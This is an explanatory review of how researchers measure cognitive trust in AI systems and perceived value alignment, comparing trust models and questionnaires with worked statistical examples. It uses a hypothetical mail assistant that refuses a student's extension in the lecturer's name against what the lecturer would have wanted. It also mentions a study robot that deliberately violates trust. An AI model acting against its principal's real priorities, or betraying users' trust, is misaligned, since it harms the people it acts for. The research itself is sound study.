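# Measuring cognitive trust in an AI collaborator, and how it relates to perceived value alignment

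## What cognitive trust is, and what it is not

Cognitive trust is a person's belief, based on evidence or on impressions of ability, that a system is competent and reliable enough to depend on. Organisational psychologists measured it between colleagues. Engineers applied the broader idea of trust to autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers in human-computer interaction now apply it to robots, chatbots and AI agents that act on someone's behalf. As those agents do more without supervision, researchers have also begun to ask whether users think the agents share their values. Some studies now measure both cognitive trust and this perceived value alignment, which are easy to confuse.

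*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how cognitive trust differs from perceived value alignment. A digital assistant answers mail for someone, say a lecturer, who is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer cares about consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the lecturer's name, citing the lecturer's rules. But the lecturer would have granted this request, because the emergency was severe enough to outweigh the rule. The assistant had the information and the precedents but lacked the values behind them.

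The lecturer can still think the assistant competent, because it found the right precedents, applied them correctly and wrote a courteous email. A lecturer who expects the same standard next week has cognitive trust in the assistant. Affective trust is based on feelings of warmth, care and emotional closeness, and the lecturer may have plenty of it for a friendly assistant or none. Reliance is what the lecturer does, which here was to let the assistant send email unchecked. Perceived value alignment is how far the lecturer judges that the assistant's values, goals and preferences match the lecturer's own. The refusal directly damages perceived value alignment. It may or may not damage the other three, and researchers who measure only one of the four cannot find out.

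### Three models of trust

The distinction between cognitive and affective trust comes mainly from McAllister (1995), *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, which surveyed 194 managers and professionals about colleagues in other departments. The people he first approached each named one colleague they worked well with and one they worked with less well, so that the ratings would vary. He defined cognition-based trust as resting on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, and affect-based trust as resting on mutual care and concern. He expected people to see a colleague as dependable before developing affect-based trust, since people rarely invest emotionally in someone who lets them down. He also thought that affect-based trust, once strong, could continue without the evidence it developed from.

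The two kinds of trust seem to matter for different decisions. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a 2024 study of trust at work, found that high cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for high affect-based trust when people said whether they would rely on a colleague, but not when they said whether they would confide in one.

A second model, published the same year, is purely theoretical. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends partly on the trusting person's general disposition and partly on how trustworthy the other party seems. Perceived trustworthiness has three components: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and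 integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable). Taking a risk is separate from being willing to, and people do it when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. For example, employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, but this doesn't make them willing to bring the boss bad news.

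Their definition covers parties whom the trusting person sees as acting of their own volition, and they say outright that a farmer who plants crops does not trust the weather. Machines fall awkwardly in between. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, adapted the idea by reviewing research on trust between people alongside research on automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve an individual's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Three kinds of information support it:

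- performance, or what the automation does and how reliably it does it;
- process, or how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation;
- purpose, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

Lee and See treat trust as one step in a chain borrowed from attitude research. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention may lead to use. They define trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour at the end of the chain. Other factors also affect intention and behaviour, such as workload, confidence in one's own skill, or having no time to switch the machine on. They therefore object to defining trust as an intention, roughly as Mayer and colleagues do, because a measure of intention also picks up everything else that shapes the intention.

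A reliance intention is what a person says they would be willing to leave to a system, and it can differ from what they later do. More reliance is not always better. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do.

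Research on AI advice has turned the same concern into a behavioural standard called appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured it and points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. People may also place high trust in a system that agrees with them, without having checked its advice. The standard is a little harder to apply to the thesis extension. Most experiments on appropriate reliance need a correct answer to score people against, and whether a student deserves more time has no correct answer apart from what the lecturer would want on reflection.

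The word "trust" can refer to a belief, an attitude or a willingness, depending on which model a researcher follows. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviews the available methods and sorts them by the model of Mayer and colleagues. The review counts six main components in the model, only one of which is trust itself, and finds that many so-called trust measures capture one of the others. Cognitive trust, as the belief that a system is competent and reliable, is closest to what Mayer and colleagues call perceived ability and what Lee and See call performance. By their definitions, this belief precedes trust and is a basis for it.

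### Whether values belong inside trust

Some of these definitions already contain a judgement about values. Integrity depends on whether the trustor finds the other party's principles acceptable. A lecturer who finds the assistant's rule-following heartless would rate its integrity lower, however accurately it followed the rules. Lee and See's concept of purpose also involves values. They liken it to benevolence and say that between people it can take the form of value congruence, a term they take from the management researchers Sitkin and Roth. Mayer and colleagues say that Sitkin and Roth's value congruence parallels integrity, so the same idea appears under two different components of trust.

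For Mayer and colleagues, benevolence means goodwill towards a particular person. Lee and See later summarise it as the extent to which the other party's intentions and motivations line up with one's own, which is very close to a definition of value alignment. Mayer and colleagues say that an employee who sees that a new supervisor has similar attitudes and preferences will think the supervisor more benevolent. They treat similarity as a cause of perceived benevolence, whereas Lee and See's summary nearly merges the two.

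McAllister kept values out. None of his eleven questionnaire statements asks whether the colleague holds the same values or principles as the respondent.

The content of a trust questionnaire affects every comparison between trust and perceived alignment. If the questionnaire includes statements about integrity or good intentions, some of its correlation with perceived alignment comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice. If it covers only competence, a correlation is more informative, because it suggests that people who think a system is competent also tend to think it shares their values, or the reverse.

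Even judgments of competence may depend on values, though. Whether the assistant in the example was competent depends on what its task was. Mayer and colleagues write that asking whether you trust someone raises a further question: "trust them to do what?" If the task was to apply the lecturer's rules, the assistant did it well. If the task was to decide in the lecturer's place, the assistant needed to understand the lecturer's priorities, and someone could fairly call it incompetent for not answering as the lecturer would have. When a questionnaire asks whether the system is "reliable", respondents must choose between these readings themselves, and the second becomes more natural the more a system decides for its user. The distinction between cognitive trust and perceived alignment is therefore clearest for narrow tasks with agreed goals.

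### Actual and perceived alignment

The lecturer judges the assistant by its emails and cannot see what its software optimises or what would make it act differently next time. A system's actual alignment is the match between how it is disposed to act and what its user values, while perceived alignment is the user's inference about that match. Trust is similarly related to trustworthiness, since a system can deserve more or less trust than it gets.

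Specialists also have trouble with actual value alignment. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, drew on 172 research articles and found that authors defined the term loosely, if at all. They add that many AI systems are opaque, which makes it hard to determine what influence values have inside them. They define alignment as a continuing process between people and autonomous agents, in which abstract values have to be expressed in varied situations.

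Hegemann and colleagues build on that account and distinguish three levels. Values are broad guiding priorities, such as fairness or care. Goals are the concrete ends a person pursues in a given situation, and preferences rank the available options. A user can only infer values from particular choices, and the inference can be wrong. The refusal would look the same whether the assistant had put consistency above care or had weighed them as the lecturer does but misjudged how serious the emergency was. A kind email granting the extension would have been equally ambiguous, since an assistant that grants every request would have sent it too.

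Two parts of the judgement can also differ. Value understanding is whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user, and value manifestation is whether its actions and outcomes reflect what the user wants. A lecturer might feel well understood by an assistant that explained the dilemma sensitively and then refused the student anyway. To avoid relying on perception, researchers can set a system's values in advance and compare them with the participant's. They then know how similar the values are, but only for the values they chose to build in.

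### How answers become scores

All these judgements are latent variables, which means researchers have to infer them from something they can record, usually people's responses to statements. In an invented example, five users of the mail assistant rate four statements, called items, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
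| The assistant is good at handling my mail | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I can count on it not to make careless mistakes | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| The assistant cares about me | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| I would miss it if I lost it | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. The two competence items correlate at .92 here, and so do the two warmth items, but correlations between competence and warmth items range only from .41 to .61. Factor analysis looks for such clusters in much larger tables, with dozens of items and hundreds of respondents, and estimates how few underlying quantities could account for them. The researcher decides what to call each cluster. Sometimes a cluster is an artefact of how the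 items are phrased. For example, questionnaires often include negatively phrased items, which researchers reverse before scoring, and if those items group together merely because of their phrasing, the result is called a wording effect.

Items that belong together form a subscale, and a person's score is usually their average. Ben scores 6 for competence and 2 for warmth, so he has cognitive trust in the assistant and hardly any affective trust. Across all five users, the two subscales correlate at .53. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. Here it is 29 per cent.

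Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one subscale agree with each other. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which for items of similar spread is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Many researchers want at least .70, and Hegemann and colleagues treat .95 as a warning that items repeat one another. Alpha climbs with length. Three items that correlate at a weak .30 give .56, and twelve such items give .84, so a long questionnaire can reach a respectable alpha even when its items have only a loose connection.

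McAllister measured cognition-based trust with six items (alpha .91) and affect-based trust with five (alpha .89). The two scores correlated at .63, so they shared about 40 per cent of their variance. Random error in the answers lowers correlations, and correcting for it raises this one to about .70. The overlap is large for two supposedly different things, but a statistical model that treated them as one fitted the answers significantly worse.

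Researchers cannot tell from overlap alone whether a score measures what its label says, so they also examine how it relates to other measures. Convergent validity is evidence that a score correlates with measures it should resemble, and discriminant validity is evidence that it is distinct from measures of other things. McAllister also had supervisors rate the same colleagues' job performance. Their ratings correlated at .40 with cognition-based trust and at .18 with affect-based trust, as expected if cognition-based trust reflects competence. He had also asked the managers how much they monitored and worked around the colleague, but he dropped this measure because he could not statistically separate their answers from low cognition-based trust. In effect, asking people about their own cautious behaviour had measured their trust a second time. For a related reason, Mayer and colleagues insisted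 that researchers should observe risk-taking itself rather than rely on people's stated willingness to take risks.

The same tests apply to perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues showed people from the US and the UK either a video of a self-driving car making a turn or a written chat with an AI travel agent; nobody used a working system. Among the 225 respondents whose answers passed screening, value manifestation correlated with total trust at .637 and value understanding at .595, so they shared about 41 and 35 per cent of their variance with trust. Their correlations with a general liking for technology were only .169 and .111. Perceived alignment and trust overlapped about as much as McAllister's two kinds of trust did. It is hard to say how much of that overlap reflects a real connection between the judgements, because each respondent filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting,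 after a single short scene.

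## The questionnaires and what they ask

Researchers mostly measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 89 per cent of publications. Some researchers write their own statements for a single study, which makes results hard to compare. Others use a questionnaire built to measure trust in colleagues, factory controllers, decision aids or robots. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) compares the most cited questionnaires and shows that they are based on different definitions of trust. Only a few questionnaires have a subscale called cognitive trust, so researchers who use the others have to decide which items measure it.

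### Statements about colleagues, rewritten for robots

McAllister wrote 48 candidate statements about a colleague and asked eleven scholars of organisational behaviour to sort them into cognition-based trust, affect-based trust, both or neither. He kept 20 that the scholars found unambiguous, then cut those to eleven after testing them on business students. One cognition-based statement is about the colleague's "professionalism and dedication", and one affect-based statement is about the sense of loss if either person had to transfer to another job.

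Robotics researchers have adapted McAllister's statements about colleagues to ask about robots. Anzabi and Umemuro made a widely used version for a small humanoid robot that chatted with students. They combined McAllister's statements with some from Johnson and Grayson's work on customers' trust in service providers, for a total of nine cognitive and seven affective statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average of each set is its score. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used this version with 80 students and a robotic dog.

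Some of the nine cognitive statements are about competence, such as "I have good reason to doubt its competence", which researchers reverse-score before averaging. Others are about what other people think of the robot. McAllister's managers could know how a colleague's other workmates felt, but a student who met a robot half an hour ago can only guess. In another statement, the respondent reports having no reservation about acting on the robot's advice, which is closer to an intention to rely on the robot than to a belief about it. The average combines a judgement of ability, a guess about reputation and a willingness to follow advice.

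### Questionnaires for automation

Research on trust in automation began in earnest with Bonnie Muir's work in the 1980s, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Muir drew on a theory that people in close relationships come to find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in them. She and Neville Moray tested her ideas on people running a simulated milk-pasteurising plant. Robotics researchers later adopted a short version of her questionnaire, in which people rate how well they can predict the machine's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future situations, and how much they trust it overall. Researchers can average the four ratings or follow each one separately. The predictability and dependability questions fit cognitive trust well. The faith question is meant to measure trust that goes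 beyond the evidence, and the overall question doesn't specify which kind of trust to rate.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, had participants judge how similar the words were, and wrote twelve statements based on the resulting clusters. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven statements are positive, such as "the system is dependable", and five are negative, including one that describes the system as deceptive. They designed the scale for automation in general. Scharowski and colleagues report that it is now by far the most common trust scale in research on people and AI. More than half of the publications that use it change the wording, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few researchers check whether the altered scale still works.

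Researchers score the twelve answers in two ways. Some reverse the negative items and average all twelve into one trust score. Others average the seven positive items as trust and the five negative ones as distrust, an approach that later tests of the scale support. The choice matters when a respondent has mixed feelings. If someone gives every statement a 5, reversing turns the five negative answers into 3s, so the single score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12, or 4.2, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Scored separately, trust and distrust are both 5, which is fairly high.

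The scale has no cognitive subscale. It mixes statements about reliability with others about integrity, deception and harm, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* matches the scale's content to all three of Mayer and colleagues' components: ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone who thinks a shopping assistant works perfectly, but for the shop's benefit, would get a middling total, as would someone who thinks it means well but makes mistakes. The total is therefore a poor choice for comparing trust with perceived value alignment.

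Madsen and Gregor (2000) wrote their human-computer trust scale for decision aids, meaning software that analyses a problem and recommends what to do. Respondents state how far they agree with 25 statements, five for each of five subscales. Three subscales make up the cognitive side:

- perceived reliability ("The system analyzes problems consistently");
- perceived technical competence ("The system has sound knowledge about this type of problem built into it");
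- perceived understandability, or whether users know how the system behaves and how it will help them.

The affective side consists of faith and personal attachment. Faith includes believing the system's advice without knowing it is correct, and attachment includes feeling a sense of loss if the system became unavailable, much as in McAllister's statement about a colleague. Including understandability on the cognitive side is debatable, because a user can fully understand a simple spam filter and still think it incompetent, or depend daily on a translation program without knowing how it works.

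Körber (2019) treats understanding as a separate quantity. He drew on the models of Mayer and colleagues and of Lee and See, and published his Trust in Automation questionnaire in a volume on transport ergonomics. Respondents rate 19 statements from 1 to 5, and researchers average six subscales:

- reliability and competence, six items ("The system works reliably");
- understanding and predictability, four items ("The system reacts unpredictably", reversed);
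- familiarity with similar systems, two items;
- intention of developers, two items ("The developers take my well-being seriously");
- propensity to trust automated systems in general, three items;
- trust in automation, two items ("I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system").

The first subscale most closely matches cognitive trust. Familiarity and propensity describe the respondent more than the system, so averaging all 19 items would give an experienced user a higher score than a new user with the same opinion of the system. The two items about developers are useful because people may find it odd to rate a car's goodwill but can rate the goodwill of the company that made it. Those answers still provide little evidence about whether the system understands a particular user's priorities.

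*Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, credits Körber's development work with 8 of 13 recommended steps. The expert reviewers note that he had fewer than ten respondents per initial item and added two items after finishing the analysis. They also judge that the final items do not capture his definition of trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. That last fault matters less for a study of cognitive trust, because the researcher wants to measure beliefs about the system's competence.

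### Capacity trust and moral trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman recall in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) that the trust measures available in 2017 took too long to fill in, lacked a theory, had statistical weaknesses or came from research on people or automation. They wanted a short one that people could apply to humans, robots, AI and even animals. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), they cut an initial 62 items to 32 and then to 16, all single words or short phrases.

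The MDMT (Ullman and Malle, 2019) has 16 items, divided into four subscales of four. The reliable subscale (e.g. "reliable", "someone you can count on") and the capable subscale (e.g. "skilled", "meticulous") together measure capacity trust, which is the part that counts as cognitive trust. The ethical subscale (e.g. "has integrity") and the sincere subscale (e.g. "candid") measure moral trust. Respondents rate each item from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very), and a score is the average of its items' ratings.

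Respondents can also tick "Does Not Fit", and researchers then treat the answer as missing. Without this option, somebody who thinks a vacuum cleaner can't be sincere would have to give it a low rating, as if it were insincere. But two people's moral trust scores may then come from different items, so it helps to report how many people ticked the box.

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tested the four subscales with 798 people. In each of four scenarios, a robot's behaviour became more or less reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. The changes affected scores on all four subscales, but the overall pattern best fitted two kinds of trust, one combining reliable and capable and the other combining ethical and sincere. This is a reason for studies of cognitive trust to report the reliable and capable subscales as a single capacity trust score.

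A second version of the MDMT has 20 items and calls capacity trust "performance trust". Its moral side has three subscales, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists as ethical, transparent and benevolent. The benevolent items include "kind" and "considerate", which other researchers would count as affective trust. The MDMT has no affective side, so items about warmth fall under moral trust.

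Respondents to Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI answer in percentages, which is unusual. They estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, incompetent, friendly, part of the team and so on, for up to 40 items (HRI Scale Database, *Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024). A percentage suits reliability, since a robot can fail one time in ten, but it is less clear what being friendly 70 per cent of the time would mean. The full scale combines competence with friendliness, so its total measures general trust.

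### Placing a system between opposite adjectives

*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) keeps McAllister's two kinds of trust but replaces his statements with pairs of opposite adjectives. Respondents rate an AI agent on a scale between the two adjectives, such as unreliable and reliable, or apathetic and empathetic. This format, called a semantic differential, reduces the effect of some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

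The researchers took 56 adjectives from five earlier models of trust, including McAllister's and Madsen and Gregor's. They removed synonyms and looked up an opposite for each remaining word, which left 33 pairs. They expected 20 of these to measure cognitive trust and 13 to measure affective trust.

Nobody in the development study used an AI system. Participants read short texts that set a scene and described an agent in three sentences. Five features of the text varied, with two options each, which makes 2⁵ = 32 scenarios:

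- the agent deserved high or low trust;
- the text conveyed this through the agent's ability or through its emotional manner;
- the participant was meeting the agent for the first time or had met it before;
- the stakes were high (medical diagnosis or a self-driving taxi) or low (personal training or a study tutor);
- the agent was an AI or a human.

Shang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read two scenarios, rated the agent from −2 to 2 on all 33 pairs, and answered one question about general trust on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded 49 people for failing attention checks, giving uniform ratings or taking an unusual amount of time, and analysed the other 151.

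Factor analysis pointed to two underlying quantities. The researchers kept a pair only if it had a clear connection with one factor (a loading above .4) and a weak one with the other (below .3, and no more than half as strong). Six pairs failed, among them malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere. Answers to these pairs followed both kinds of trust, so the final scale has lost most of its direct wording about good intentions. By their positive ends, the 27 remaining pairs are:

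- **Cognitive trust (18):** reliable, consistent, predictable, dependable, dedicated, careful, believable, knowledgeable, competent, effective, experienced, proficient, rational, reasonable, understandable, transparent, honest, fair.
- **Affective trust (9):** empathetic, sensitive, personal, caring, altruistic, cordial, responsive, open-minded, patient.

The cognitive factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the answers and the affective factor for 23 per cent. Cronbach's alpha was .98 for the cognitive items and .96 for the affective ones, high enough to suggest that items repeat one another. An alpha of .98 with 18 items implies an average correlation of about .73 between items, while Razin and Feigh recommend an average between .15 and .50. Competent, proficient and effective are near-synonyms, so a much shorter scale would probably work almost as well.

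The scenarios may also have inflated these figures. Half the texts described a good agent and half a bad one, and readers of a very negative description will rate the agent low on nearly everything. That raises the correlations between items, and probably also the correlation between the two factors, which was .78, slightly higher than the correlation between McAllister's two kinds of trust.

The cognitive score responded more to descriptions of the agent's ability, and the affective score more to descriptions of its emotional manner. When a text conveyed high trust through ability, the cognitive score was 2.06 points higher than for the low-trust text, and the affective score was 1.34 points higher. When a text conveyed high trust through emotional manner, the cognitive score was 1.52 points higher and the affective score 2.26 points higher. Describing the agent as caring therefore raised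 the cognitive score even without added praise for its skill.

In a regression that held the other score constant, one extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.88 more points of general trust, compared with only 0.25 for affective trust. The wording of the general trust question favoured this result, because it was about trusting the assistant "to provide you with the guidance and service you needed", which is largely a matter of competence.

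Shang and colleagues then ran two studies using written conversations they had generated with ChatGPT. In the first, 44 people compared screenshots of a warm and a cold chatbot replying to a lonely user. On a seven-point scale, the warm one scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust. The two scores predicted general trust about equally well (0.55 for cognitive and 0.49 for affective), perhaps because warmth is part of comforting someone. Manor and colleagues have since found that attentive behaviour can raise cognitive trust in a physical robot too.

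The researchers also used this study to confirm the two-factor structure, but the statistics they report don't match the final scale. Their test has 494 degrees of freedom, the number for a two-factor model of all 33 original pairs, while a model of the final 27 would have 323. The good fit they report therefore only weakly supports the version they recommend.

In the second study, 168 people read conversations about a Wi-Fi problem and a personal conflict, with the AI's competence and warmth each set high or low. They also rated the AI on the MDMT's moral items. Cognitive trust again predicted general trust best (0.85), followed by affective trust (0.36), and moral trust added almost nothing (0.03). Neither conversation raised much of a moral question, so moral trust could still matter elsewhere. Warmth raised general trust by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale when competence was low,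 but made almost no difference when competence was high.

In a factor analysis of all the items together, six cognitive items (rational, consistent, predictable, understandable, careful and believable) grouped with ethical, principled and "has integrity" rather than with the other cognitive items. People seem to have connected behaving consistently with having principles, at least when judging a chatbot from two conversations.

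### One user, two cognitive trust scores

The questionnaires draw the boundary of cognitive trust in different places.

| Questionnaire | Built for | Answers | Items closest to cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister, Anzabi and Umemuro's version | Social robots | 1 to 7, agreement | 9 cognitive items, including reputation |
| Muir, short version | Industrial automation | Numerical ratings | Predictability and dependability questions |
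| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | Automation in general | 1 to 7 | No subscale; "dependable" and "reliable" come closest |
| Madsen and Gregor | Decision aids | Agreement | 15 items on reliability, competence and understandability |
| Körber | Automated systems | 1 to 5, agreement | 6 items on reliability and competence |
| MDMT, 2019 version | Robots and people | 0 to 7, or "Does Not Fit" | 8 capacity items |
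| Shang and colleagues | AI agents | Position between two opposites | 18 items, including honesty and fairness |

A lecturer might think that their mail assistant works reliably and writes well, but that it was unfair to refuse a thesis extension the lecturer would have granted. On the MDMT, this lecturer might rate the eight capacity items 6, 7, 5, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 6. The average is 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 7, or 86 per cent of the maximum.

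Shang and colleagues' scale uses answers from −3 to +3. The lecturer gives +2 to each of the twelve adjectives from "reliable" to "proficient". The other six get +1 for rational, 0 for understandable and honest, −2 for reasonable and transparent, and −3 for fair. The average of all 18 answers is 1.0, which is 67 per cent of the way from the lowest possible answer to the highest. The first twelve adjectives alone would have given 83 per cent, close to the MDMT result.

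Nearly all of the gap comes from the last six adjectives. A researcher using the MDMT would conclude that cognitive trust stayed high after the refusal and would look for a drop in moral trust, while one using the other scale would report that cognitive trust had fallen. The two scales would probably also correlate differently with perceived value alignment.

### One question after every trial

Few people would rate 18 adjectives after each of 40 emails, so researchers who track trust over time often ask a single question, such as how much the participant trusts the assistant right now, answered on a slider from 0 to 100. If a user's ratings stay near 80 for seven emails, drop to 45 after a mistake in the eighth, and climb back to 70 by the fifteenth, a questionnaire given only at the end would miss the drop and the recovery.

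The slider can't show which kind of trust fell, because the rating could drop whether the user decided that the assistant was careless, that it was cold, or that it had the wrong priorities. A single answer also contains more random error than an average of several, and researchers cannot calculate its internal consistency. Razin and Feigh describe a popular two-question alternative that John Lee and Neville Moray developed in the 1990s. People rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing the task themselves. This helps explain why someone takes over from a machine, but it still treats trust as a single quantity.

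A slider and a questionnaire can rank two partners differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 34 online participants worked with a partner described as a robot and 33 with one described as a person. Single slider ratings during the task averaged 3.30 for the robot and 3.66 for the person, while scores on the MDMT questionnaire averaged 3.87 for the robot and 3.31 for the person. Neither difference is reliable, because the groups were small and the answers varied widely, but a researcher who used only one of the measures would not have seen that they disagreed.

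Repeating a longer questionnaire at a few key moments is slower but more informative. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 14 people filled in the MDMT after each of five stages of interaction with a small humanoid robot, which a hidden operator controlled. After the robot deliberately violated their trust, moral trust was significantly lower than at the first stage (p = .003). Performance trust showed no significant change (p = .07), but with so few people, it may well have fallen too, though by a smaller amount.

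## Whether the questionnaires measure what they claim

When researchers average a set of answers into one trust score, they assume that all the items reflect the same belief. They can test this assumption with confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specify in advance which items belong together, then check how closely the correlations in real answers match that grouping. The Jian scale, the most common trust questionnaire in research on AI, fails this test when researchers score it as its designers intended, but what the failure means is less clear.

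### Testing the Jian scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that distrust is simply low trust. If so, all twelve statements should measure one quantity. Scharowski and colleagues tested this in an online experiment and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They recruited 1,500 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and kept 1,485.

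Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI performed well in one video and badly in the other. The good chatbot answered easy questions correctly, for instance that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crosswalk, apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants rated the twelve statements, which referred to "the AI" instead of "the system".

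The researchers compared a one-factor model with a two-factor model that separates trust (the seven positive statements) from distrust (the five negative ones). They judged each model by three common measures of fit. The CFI compares the model's fit with that of a model in which no items are related. The RMSEA measures how far the model is from the data, allowing for its complexity, and the SRMR is roughly the average gap between predicted and actual correlations.

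| Measure | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |
| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |

The one-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model fit much better, but its RMSEA was still well above the target, so two factors do not fully describe the answers either. Both subscales had good internal consistency (alpha .94 for trust and .88 for distrust). They correlated strongly (−.70), but much less than in the original study, where the correlation was nearly perfect.

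Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to score trust and distrust separately and never to combine all twelve statements into one score. They also urge them to check the questionnaire's structure in their own data or, if they have too few participants to do so, to share the participants' answers so that others can pool them.

Even without the distrust items, the trust score is not a measure of cognitive trust, because it combines items on reliability with items on integrity, security and familiarity. The researchers didn't test whether the reliability items would separate from the others.

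### Distrust or negative phrasing

The distrust items are also the negatively phrased ones, so the two factors could reflect either two attitudes or a wording effect. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023), a discussion paper that preceded the experiment, describes three ways this artefact can arise.

Some careless respondents answer out of habit after the first few items and don't notice when a later one is phrased the other way round. Others read a negative item differently from how the researcher meant it. Someone might agree with "I am wary of the AI" because they think it sensible to be wary of any AI, including one they trust. And people with no strong opinion may give similar, middling answers to both positive and negative items, which is reasonable but looks like a contradiction once the researcher reverse-scores the negative ones.

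It takes surprisingly few such people to split a scale. Suppose that trust and distrust were exact opposites, so that anyone who averaged 6 on the trust items averaged 2 on the distrust items. The two scores would correlate at −1. Now suppose that one respondent in ten ticks the same number all the way down, so that a 6 for trust comes with a 6 for distrust. If both groups' answers centre on 4 and vary equally, the correlation becomes

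0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −.80

The trust items would still correlate perfectly with each other, as would the distrust items, so a factor analysis would show two clusters. Scharowski and Perrig cite a 1985 study by Schmitt and Stults, which found that a scale's structure can be distorted when only 10 per cent of respondents are careless. If 15 per cent were careless, the correlation in this example would be −.70, the same as in the experiment.

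Carelessness on that scale is unlikely in that survey, though. It included two items that told participants which answer to tick, and the researchers excluded only 15 of the 1,500 people for any reason. Ambiguous wording and middling opinions remain possible explanations.

The average scores for the four videos look like those of a single attitude.

| Video | Trust | Distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
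| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Car, dangerous driving | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

When the chatbot gave wrong answers, trust was 2.57 points lower and distrust 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were also nearly equal, at 2.04 and 2.05. Trust and distrust were less closely related among people who watched the same video. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −.46 within these groups, compared with −.70 overall, because much of the overall correlation comes from the contrast between good and bad AI.

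Scharowski and colleagues give more weight to how the two scores relate to emotion. Participants also rated their positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, and their negative feelings, such as distress. Trust correlated at .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −.17 and .46. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if distrust were simply the opposite of trust, its correlations with these feelings should be the same size as trust's but with opposite signs.

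But some people give high ratings to whatever they are asked about, which raises all the correlations. Suppose trust and distrust were true opposites and correlated with positive feelings at .29 and −.29. Raising both correlations by .12 would give .41 and −.17, which is what the study found. For negative feelings, raising correlations of −.39 and .39 by .07 would also match the study's results. The emotion ratings therefore fit both the view that trust and distrust are separate and the view that they are opposites.

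Researchers could get better evidence by writing each idea in both positive and negative forms, for example "the AI is honest" with "the AI is dishonest", and "the AI is reliable" with "the AI is unreliable". The factors would reflect content if answers about honesty grouped together regardless of phrasing, and wording if all the negative statements grouped together. Researchers could also fit a third model, which Scharowski and colleagues did not report, with a single trust factor plus a separate factor for negative phrasing. It would also help to find an event that changes distrust but not trust, or to show that distrust predicts people's behaviour even when their trust score is known. Scharowski and colleagues recommend studies of behaviour.

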